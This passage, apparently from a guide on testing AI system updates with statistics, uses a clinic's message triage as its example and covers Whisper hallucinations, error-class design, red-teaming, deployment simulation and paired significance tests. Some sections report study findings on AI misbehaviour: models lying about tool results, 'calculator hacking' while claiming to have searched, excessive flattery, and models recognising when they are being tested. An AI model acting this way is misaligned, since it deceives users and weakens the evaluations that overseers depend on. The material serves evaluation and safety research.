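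Their counts come to 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions per note, a ratio of about nine to one. The headline rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for inventions, differ by only a little over a factor of two because they have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, which are much more numerous than the sentences in the notes, the denominator for inventions. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for invented content. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

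### Invented sentences in transcripts

Speech-recognition researchers have long judged their systems by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

This formula's short list of error types suited systems that misheard words. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, which transcribed speech very accurately but sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had said.

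In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings in April and May 2023. About 40% came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for added text that changed between runs, then checked it by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%, and probably missed any that was the same in both runs.

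The researchers sorted the invented text by the harm it could do. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 19% included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. Made-up names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as a web link or thanks to viewers, appeared in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group, and 38% fell into at least one.

The word error rate does not show these differences. One speaker used 20 words to describe a father's plan to rescue a cat from a tree, and Whisper added "That's my daughter." Three added words in 20 give a word error rate of 15%, the same as three misheard words. A reader can usually repair a mishearing, such as Koenecke and colleagues' example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but an invented family relationship has no spoken words behind it to recover. The inventions also barely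 affect the average. The recordings contained about 14 words each, so if every invention added ten words, all 187 together would raise the word error rate by about one percentage point. An update that misheard slightly fewer words could cancel out that increase.

The average also hides who is affected. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are part of the cause. Whisper was more likely to invent text in recordings with more silence, and speakers with aphasia were silent 41% of the time, against 15% for the others.

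The researchers then tried the 187 recordings on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. None of the services invented anything comparable, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not have shown a case where only a rival failed. The clinic therefore needs to draw errors from both of its systems. Other recognisers also have the problem today. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) produced text for 25% to 29% of noise files that should have produced none.

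Whisper soon improved. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one invention that neither earlier run had contained. But in October 2024, Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up text.

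Later researchers measured inventions separately. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports a hallucination error rate beside the word error rate. Other researchers test systems on recordings without speech, where any text must be an invention, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains. The word error rate can't be calculated for these recordings because it would require dividing by the number of spoken words, which is zero.

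Even this simple measure depends on the choice of sounds and on what counts as an invention. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) and for 86.9% of those in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Zolkepli found that the model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, but that all 42 contained inventions if a lone full stop counted as one.

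Some attempts to stop the inventions caused other errors. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, made no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it repeated itself in a loop on ten of them. Its developers removed the loops by deleting words that lasted less than 50 milliseconds. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recognised just 41.1% of short phrases that people might say, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It had learned to leave clips blank too often, but a test that measured only inventions would have ranked it first.

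Reducing inventions doesn't have to make a system worse at recognising speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer inventions on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Zolkepli trained Whisper both on recordings without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. His best version wrote words for one of 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recognised 82.7% of the phrases. Both results come from the developers of the fixes, and Zolkepli's silent test set is so small that a single clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

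### How a list can reverse a comparison

When a list of error classes is drawn from the old system's errors, it may have no class for a new type of error. Testers may leave such an error out of the count or put it in the nearest class. Putting it in the nearest class keeps the total right but hides the new type. Word error rate does this when it counts an invented sentence as added words. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues guarded against this only in part. They told the model not to include an "other" class when it built their list, but they let it use one when it sorted the errors.

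Testers can also change the result by merging or splitting error classes. Suppose a doctor divides the clinic's missed urgent messages by how quickly each patient needed help.

| Missed urgent messages | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed an ambulance | 4 | 12 |
| Needed an appointment that day | 56 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The new system is clearly better when all the errors are counted as a single class, but dividing them into two classes shows that it misses three times as many emergencies as the old one. The clinic requires that the new system miss no more urgent messages than the old one. The new system would pass if the clinic applied that rule to the total, but fail if it applied the rule to each class.

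Splitting error types can also mislead. The new system does better on two of the clinic's three error types. If someone divided invented symptoms into invented pain, invented fever and invented bleeding, the new system could do better on only two of five, even though the errors were the same. If someone instead merged missed messages and invented symptoms into "errors that could harm a patient", the two systems would tie at 60 each.

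In a real example, Asgari and colleagues tested two methods of producing notes on 25 consultations each. The first method produced one major invention and ten major omissions, and the second produced two major inventions and no major omissions. The second is far better on total major errors, with two against 11, but the first is slightly better on inventions alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise either method as safer, although the numbers are tiny.

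The clinic is safer sorting errors finely at the start, since it can merge small classes later but can't split a large one without rereading every error in it. It should separate errors that differ in how much harm they do or who suffers it, and write down before the test which classes it will merge for the final comparison. If merging or splitting the classes differently changes the verdict, the person making the decision should see both versions. But if the classes are very fine, many will hold only one or two errors, too few to show which system is better.

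## Finding kinds of error the old system never made

To find new types of error, the clinic needs messages that trigger them and testers who look for more than the types already on its list.

### Why the old system's failures are a poor place to look

Testing an update only on the cases that the old system got wrong can show gains but not losses. The clinic has 360 such messages, of which the new system gets 210 right and 150 wrong. All 90 negative flips are among the other 9,640 messages, which the old system got right and this test leaves out.

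A message that gave the old system trouble may happen to reveal a new type of error, but testers can easily miss it if they aren't looking for it. OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery before it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Old failures are still worth rerunning, mainly to check that old faults haven't come back.

### Reading the disagreements

The clinic's two systems give different outputs on 300 to 320 messages, few enough for a doctor to read them all. Statistical tests on these messages can show which system is better, but the doctor reads the messages to learn how the new system fails.

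Deciding what counts as a different output is harder. If the testers compare only the urgent and routine marks, they will miss an invented symptom whenever both systems mark the message correctly. If they compare the reasons word for word, the systems will differ on almost every message, because one copies phrases and the other writes sentences. The testers could have a separate language model flag pairs of reasons that differ in meaning, then read those pairs themselves. They should also read a random sample of the messages on which the systems seem to agree, since the language model won't flag every difference.

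### Describing differences automatically

Some changes are spread too thinly to notice one case at a time, so researchers have used language models to look for patterns. In *VibeCheck* (2024), an early method, a language model lists how two sets of outputs differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). The two models being compared answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. Another language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a statement such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers then check each statement on 500 new prompts.

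This method and a rival one both revealed undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A person might welcome the tables, but a program that expects plain text could fail on them.

Kempf and colleagues also tested models with deliberately trained faults. Both methods exposed a model that gave risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts. Neither method exposed a model that silently assumed its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to those prompts. The researchers can check the differences a method reports, but they can't tell how many real differences it misses. They don't consider these methods ready to serve as safety audits on their own.

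Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, search at a finer level for words that one model generates more easily than the other in particular contexts, such as "were" in "if you were".

Unlike the error sorting by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, none of these comparisons starts from a list of wrong answers, so they can reveal changes that nobody thought to score. Many of those changes will be harmless, and someone still has to decide which are errors.

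### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. It works best when they start from what the new system can do that the old one couldn't. The clinic's new system writes its own sentences, so testers might send it messages that mention symptoms the patient doesn't have, such as "My husband has chest pain, but I only need my prescription", "No fever since Tuesday", or a list of side effects pasted from a leaflet. Researchers took the same approach when they tested Whisper on recordings without speech.

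Adversarial testing is the best of these methods for finding rare but serious errors, because testers don't have to wait for a dangerous message to arrive by chance. But its results don't show how often an error will happen in real use. If the new system invents a symptom in 30 of 100 trick messages, the clinic has learned that the error exists and what triggers it, but not how many real patients will write such messages. Testers will also miss any error that appears only in messages they don't think to try.

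Advanced language models are also difficult to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether samples of its own work came from tests or ordinary use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

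### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied a method that avoids most of these cues. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays real past conversations with the new model to see how it would have answered. GPT-5.2 took only 5.1% of the replayed conversations for tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method has five steps:

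1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
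5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the results with the forecasts.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, where rates of misbehaviour may differ. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

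The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of its members looked at the outcomes.

#### Forecasting the direction of change

The researchers compared the simulation with a test set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of forbidden content. Across the three updates, the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

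Three of the six misses on the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so the score stayed at zero while the rate of unsafe answers in real use rose, fell and rose again.

The simulation's lead is less secure than it looks from the percentages. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts. When smaller changes are included, the score is 20 to 16 out of 27. The simulation does best on larger changes, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much.

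#### Forecasting the rates

The researchers also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
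| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than simply assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average, so it failed the team's main test. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Assuming no change is hard to beat when successive models behave much alike, but it cannot warn of changes such as the tripling of lies about tools, which the simulation correctly forecast.

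#### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new misbehaviour in ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour of this sort in the releases they studied. Their automated search found it when they replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, so the method would have exposed it before GPT-5.1's release. Ordinary old conversations can therefore bring out a new error, even though old failures are a poor guide to new ones. But the evidence comes from a single, fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about, and the researchers call it limited.

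For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the team later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The simulation also predicted a decrease, so a manager who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Instead, calculator hacking became three times as common.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since corrected. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser, so it may be especially sensitive to how well the replay reproduces one. They estimate that with a perfect replay, their largest error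 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are a general problem for this method. A model that edits files or sends requests can't safely do so on live systems during a test, so another language model has to simulate the tools. In a trial on OpenAI's internal coding work, a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The clinic's system uses no tools and handles one message at a time, so its replay should be much closer to real use.

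#### A developer testing its own models

OpenAI chose the categories, graded the replies with its own model and judged its own products. It also supplied the conversations, which are private, so outsiders can't repeat the study on the same data. The team did publish its worst miss, and it corrected two mistakes even though both corrections weakened its case. One correction strengthened the difficult-prompts forecasts. The other, to a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, changed the average result from slightly better than the "no change" assumption to slightly worse.

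Outsiders can run a weaker version on public conversations. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, predictions from the public data correctly identified which of two models would behave better.

OpenAI has begun to publish forecasts of this kind. For GPT-5.5, it reported expected rates for the model alone and predicted lower rates in real use, where other safeguards also apply. Anyone comparing two systems should check that both sets of rates reflect the same safeguards.

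### How many cases to search

If an error affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that it never appears in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 5%, which for small *p* gives a simple rule:

cases needed ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

An error with a rate of 0.003% therefore takes about 100,000 cases to find. The clinic's invented symptoms, at 0.2%, would probably appear within 1,500 messages, and its full test of 10,000 messages would probably reveal errors with a rate of 0.03%. By the same rule, if testers look for a particular error in 10,000 messages and don't find it, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.03%, but they can't conclude that it is zero.

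The rule assumes that testers recognise the error the first time it appears. If they notice only half the cases, they need twice as many messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 0.00286%, at which a behaviour would appear about 20 times. The simple rule would have given about 0.0004%.

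More test cases won't help if they leave out the kinds of input the new system will receive in use. Patients may write differently in flu season, and users may give a more capable model new kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Estimating what remains unseen

The 3 ÷ *p* rule applies to one error type at a time. The clinic also wants to know how often all the types it hasn't yet seen will occur together. Statisticians estimate this with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

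share of future cases with an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ cases tested

Suppose the clinic's testers sort the new system's errors into narrow types, such as "gives the patient a relative's symptom" or "turns 'no fever' into a fever", and six of these types appear exactly once in 10,000 messages. The estimate is 6 ÷ 10,000, so error types not yet seen will affect about six in every 10,000 future messages.

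This works because the next message to arrive is about as likely to contain a new error type as a message drawn at random from the 10,000 is to contain one found nowhere in the rest. Six of the 10,000 messages contain such a type, so the chance is about six in 10,000. The estimate gives the combined rate of all unseen types, but not how many there are.

These six and the 20 invented symptoms would probably still be within the clinic's limit of 50 errors of new types. The estimate is rough, however, because it is based on only six types seen once.

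It also depends on several assumptions:

- The test messages are a random sample of the messages the system will receive, and one message doesn't affect the next. Trick messages from adversarial testing don't belong in the count.
- The testers recognise every error and sort it consistently.
- The system stays the same. If the vendor changes it during the test, the count has to start again.

The estimate also depends on how finely the clinic sorts its errors. If the clinic used only its three broad types, none would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the same effect when sorting the situations a system encounters. In motion-sensor data, the share of cases in rarely seen situations rose when they divided 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor position and intensity. Along with the estimate,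 the clinic should therefore report how finely it sorted the errors.

Testers are also likely to recalculate the estimate after each batch and stop when it looks low enough. This gives them many chances to stop on a lucky run, but an ordinary 95% limit holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a limit that remains valid however often testers check it.

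The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that fewer than 1% of further cases will show a new type of failure. She wins a little on each case that shows none and loses much more on each case that does. As long as the true share is 1% or higher, the odds are against her, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If she gets there, the testers can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. The share can't rise later, because each new type the testers see leaves fewer unseen.

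Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, sorted into 538 types of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than one in ten further sessions would show a new type. When a cheap automated grader did most of the checking, they needed only 896 reliably graded sessions, but had to run 8,943 sessions in total. A clinic that wants a limit far below one in ten will probably need many more cases, unless its system fails in far fewer ways.

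None of these figures reflects severity. A misspelled drug name and a missed heart attack each count as one type. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting situations by risk, but nobody can weight an error that nobody has imagined. As Li and colleagues point out, sampling can't establish an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

The clinic therefore needs separate stopping rules for common and for dangerous errors. It could replay past messages until the limit on unseen types falls below 20 in 10,000. It could also have a doctor and a tester write trick messages until three sessions in a row produce no new error that could seriously harm a patient. The second rule has no statistical guarantee, but it directs effort at the errors that random messages are least likely to reveal.

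## Comparing the two systems on the same cases

On the clinic's 10,000 test messages, the new system made 240 errors and the old one 360. Another 10,000 messages would have given different numbers, so the testers need to estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance. They need an estimate for each error type as well as for the total, because the clinic's standard sets separate limits for missed urgent messages and for new types of error.

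### One shared test or two separate ones

If the clinic tested each system on a different batch of messages, the new system might look better only because its batch was easier. When both systems process the same messages, a hard batch raises both error counts, and the difference between them changes much less.

To measure that difference, testers can score each message 1 if only the old system got it wrong, −1 if only the new system did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the *paired difference*, which equals the fall in the error rate. Let *b* be the number of messages that only the old system got wrong, *c* the number that only the new one got wrong, and *n* the number tested:

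paired difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (210 − 90) ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 percentage points

The variance of the scores is the average squared score, (b + c) ÷ n, minus the square of the average score. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, roughly the distance by which a test of this size tends to miss the true value:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √298.6 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.17 percentage points

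A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.9 to 1.5 points. If each system were tested on a separate batch of 10,000 messages, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 points. The clinic would then need about 19,500 messages per system to match the precision of the shared test.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the systems fail on the same messages. The clinic's two systems share 150 errors, compared with about nine if their errors were unrelated, so pairing cuts the variance of the comparison by nearly half. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example where the cut is a third, and notes that pairing requires no extra test questions.

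Quinn McNemar published the usual significance test for such data in 1947. Suppose the two systems were equally prone to error. Each of the 300 messages that only one system got wrong would then be like a coin toss, with an even chance of being the old system's error or the new one's. In 300 tosses, the expected count is 150, with a standard deviation of √300 ÷ 2, or 8.7. The old system's count was 210, nearly seven standard deviations too high. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the test in its common form, which includes a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers:

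χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 119² ÷ 300 = 47.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good systems would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. When the counts are small, testers should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does in comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama.

The test is especially sensitive when the two systems rarely disagree, because each disagreement adds noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that a one-sided version, which tests only for deterioration, can detect an accuracy loss as small as 0.3%.

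These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If one patient sends five messages about the same rash, the systems may get all five right or all five wrong, so the clinic learns less from them than from messages sent by five different patients. Testers can correct for this by treating each patient's messages as a group. This correction can make a large difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on a public ranking called MMLU-Pro. The test had too few questions to reliably separate the two models in four of the nine neighbouring pairs. The number rose to six when he accounted for the relationship between questions on the same subject.

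### Each error type separately

Suppose that all 20 invented symptoms were in messages the old system handled correctly. The testers can then fill in the paired counts for each type:

| Error type | Both systems | Only old | Only new | Change per 10,000 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed urgent message | 15 | 45 | 25 | −20 | −36 to −4 |
| False alarm | 135 | 165 | 45 | −120 | −148 to −92 |
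| Invented symptom | 0 | 0 | 20 | +20 | +12 to +31 |
| All errors | 150 | 210 | 90 | −120 | −154 to −86 |

The fall in false alarms is slightly more certain than the fall in total errors, but the fall in missed urgent messages is much less certain. The new system might prevent as few as four misses per 10,000 messages or as many as 36, which is more than half of the old system's 60. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would be about 2% by McNemar's test. This is fairly good evidence that the new system is better, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain. The clinic would need four times as many messages to halve the width of the interval.

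The old system can't invent symptoms, so only the new system's rate of doing so is uncertain. A count as high as 20 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 12 per 10,000, and a count as low as 20 would be unlikely if it were above about 31. Even a rate of 31 would be below the clinic's limit of 50 errors of new types.

Sometimes two systems differ on too few cases for any test to be useful. When two equally good systems differ on only five cases, all five will favour the same system 6% of the time. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) skips the test when the systems differ on fewer than five cases. It also reports a 14.3-percentage-point gap in accuracy between two models that was not statistically significant. A gap that large would matter to most users if it were real, but the test could not establish whether it was.

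### Showing that the new system is no worse

A result that isn't significant can hide serious harm. In one division of the clinic's missed messages, the old system missed four patients who needed an ambulance and the new one missed 12. Suppose both systems missed one of these patients, the old one alone missed three others, and the new one alone missed 11. Equally good systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to three in 5.7% of tests. Because this is above the usual 5% threshold, the vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference" in missed emergencies, although the number had tripled. A smaller test would have been even more likely to find no significant difference.

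In a non-inferiority test, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, testers assume that the new system is worse by more than a set margin unless they find enough evidence to reject that assumption. This non-inferiority margin is the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse". In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a method passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for its worsening is below the margin. The clinic's data on emergencies are compatible with an increase of more than a dozen per 10,000 messages, so the new system would fail with any margin the clinic is likely to accept.

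Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the choice between these rules. Their imaginary update improved results for 31 groups of users but made them slightly worse than the margin allowed for one. With 512 test cases per group, they counted how often each rule would release it in 20,000 trials:

| Rule for releasing the update | Harmful update released |
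| --- | --- |
| No group shows significant harm | 99.7% |
| No group's measured loss exceeds the margin | 40.9% |
| Every group passes a non-inferiority test | 2.6% |

The harm was only a tenth larger than the margin, so each wrong release would have done little damage beyond what the margin allowed. A much larger harm would be easier to detect. Still, the middle row shows a problem with the clinic's standard, which compares the number of urgent messages each system misses in the test. A new system that was really a little worse could often pass by luck. The clinic should apply the limit to the end of the interval instead.

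The clinic should base each margin on the harm that the extra errors would do:

- **Missed urgent messages:** The clinic accepts no increase, so the margin is zero. This is stricter than it sounds, because a new system exactly as good as the old one would pass only about 2.5% of the time. To pass reliably, it has to be clearly better. The clinic's new system passes, since even the unfavourable end of its interval is four fewer misses.
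- **False alarms:** If each takes three minutes and the nurses can spare 90 minutes per 10,000 messages, the margin is 30. The new system passes easily.
- **Missed emergencies:** Suppose the clinic would tolerate an increase of fewer than two per 10,000. If the systems differed on emergencies as often as in this test but were equally good, the clinic would need over 130,000 messages for even an even chance of showing it. It would do better to collect several hundred past emergency messages and test both systems on those.

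Other ways to set a margin can give strange results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* used a margin of two percentage points, the smallest that its paired comparison could show. The paper advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review, and two points would let the clinic's new system miss 200 more urgent messages per 10,000. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, sets the margin at half of an existing method's benefit, with a minimum based on the noise in the test. The clinic's old system keeps 440 urgent messages out of the ordinary queue, so the margin would be 220. The minimum is also unsuitable for safety, because it would allow more harm when the test is noisier.

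A margin above zero is easiest to defend when the new system has advantages that the test doesn't measure. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost and simpler implementation as examples. But the small losses that a margin allows can add up over a series of updates.

### Many error types and many groups

Suppose the clinic tests for harm in 20 groups of patients, defined by age, language and so on, and uses the 5% significance level for each. Even if the new system is no worse for anyone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.25% here.

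That correction is useful for someone who wants to claim that a particular group is worse off, but it makes harm harder to detect, which is the opposite of what a rule for releasing software should do. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the rule that released an update unless it showed significant harm released the harmful update 92.7% of the time with one group, and 99.7% of the time with 32 groups and the correction.

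No correction for multiple testing is necessary if the new system must pass a non-inferiority test in every group. A system that is unacceptably worse for one group must pass that group's test to be approved, and the chance of this stays small however many other tests there are. But requiring every pass also makes it harder for good systems to be approved. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing all of them. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tested their method on real models that recognise handwritten digits. They had too little data to approve any update, and kept the old model every time.

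Small groups make this worse. If patients who write in a second language send a tenth of the clinic's messages, they will send only about seven urgent messages that one system misses and the other catches. A split of seven to none would be significant, but six to one would not. The clinic should choose a few groups it has reason to worry about and collect extra messages from them.

Testing several new systems makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, and tested them on the same data. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the permitted rate of false passes by the number of candidates, this fell to 3.0%. A vendor who adjusts a failed system and retests it on the same messages also gets extra chances to pass by luck, so the clinic should keep some messages in reserve. Mandujano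 Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to ranking several models and recommends allowing for the number of comparisons.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Deciding the right answer for each test message is usually the most expensive part of the comparison. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a method that reduces this work. If both systems mark a message the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the message adds zero to the paired difference and labelling it doesn't help show which system is better. The clinic's two systems mark only 280 of the 10,000 messages differently, so a doctor could compare their marks by labelling those 280.

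The method has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Run both systems on incoming cases and record whether their outputs agree. This requires computing time but no labels.
3. Keep a running upper limit on the disagreement rate. If it falls below the tolerance, pass the update without any labels, because the error rate can't have risen by more than the share of cases on which the systems disagree.
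4. Otherwise, choose disagreements at random for people to label. Give each label a weight that makes up for the disagreements left out, so that one chosen with a probability of one in four counts four times.
5. Update the interval for the change in the error rate after each case. Pass the update if the upper end falls below the tolerance, and raise an alarm if the lower end rises above zero.

The guarantee holds however often the testers check the interval, as it does with the gambler's bet used to search for unseen failures. The testers can use another AI model to pick out suspicious disagreements, and the result stays valid even if that model picks badly, provided every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected. But the interval would be wrong if they chose cases because they already knew how those cases turned out, for example if the clinic labelled messages because patients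 had complained about them.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models whose true error rates he knew. With a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. These updates were mostly minor changes, such as retraining or storing a model's numbers less precisely. In 163 audits of harmless updates where the models disagreed too often to avoid labelling, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when he labelled every case. The method caught 651 of 660 accuracy drops of at least two points and raised no alarms in 2,406 audits of models that had not become worse.

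This requires much less labelling, but an update that passes without labels could still add as many errors as the tolerance allows. A tolerance of one percentage point allows 100 more errors per 10,000 messages. Suppose a new system disagreed with the clinic's old one on only 90 messages, all of them urgent messages that it newly missed. Misses would rise from 60 to 150, and with enough traffic the update would still pass without anyone reading a message. A clinic that accepts no increase in missed messages can never use this shortcut. Labelling only disagreements also leaves out the 15 urgent messages that both systems missed, so the clinic can't use it to check an absolute limit.

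DISCERN offers no guarantee for open-ended text scored by a judge, because a judge may score two written reasons differently even when they mean the same thing. The clinic could use the method for its urgent and routine marks but would have to check the reasons separately.

The evidence is also limited because the paper is a preprint by a single author, who built the rival methods he compared against and plans to release the code on publication. Most of his updates changed only the last stage of a classifier. The language models in his 70 pairs were small, and he tested them on sorting short texts into categories. When he made the incoming cases change in sudden bursts, the 95% interval failed to contain the value it was estimating in about 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5%.

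### A system card, category by category

AI developers often publish comparisons by category in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on difficult prompts taken from real use. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
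| Violent wrongdoing | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 |
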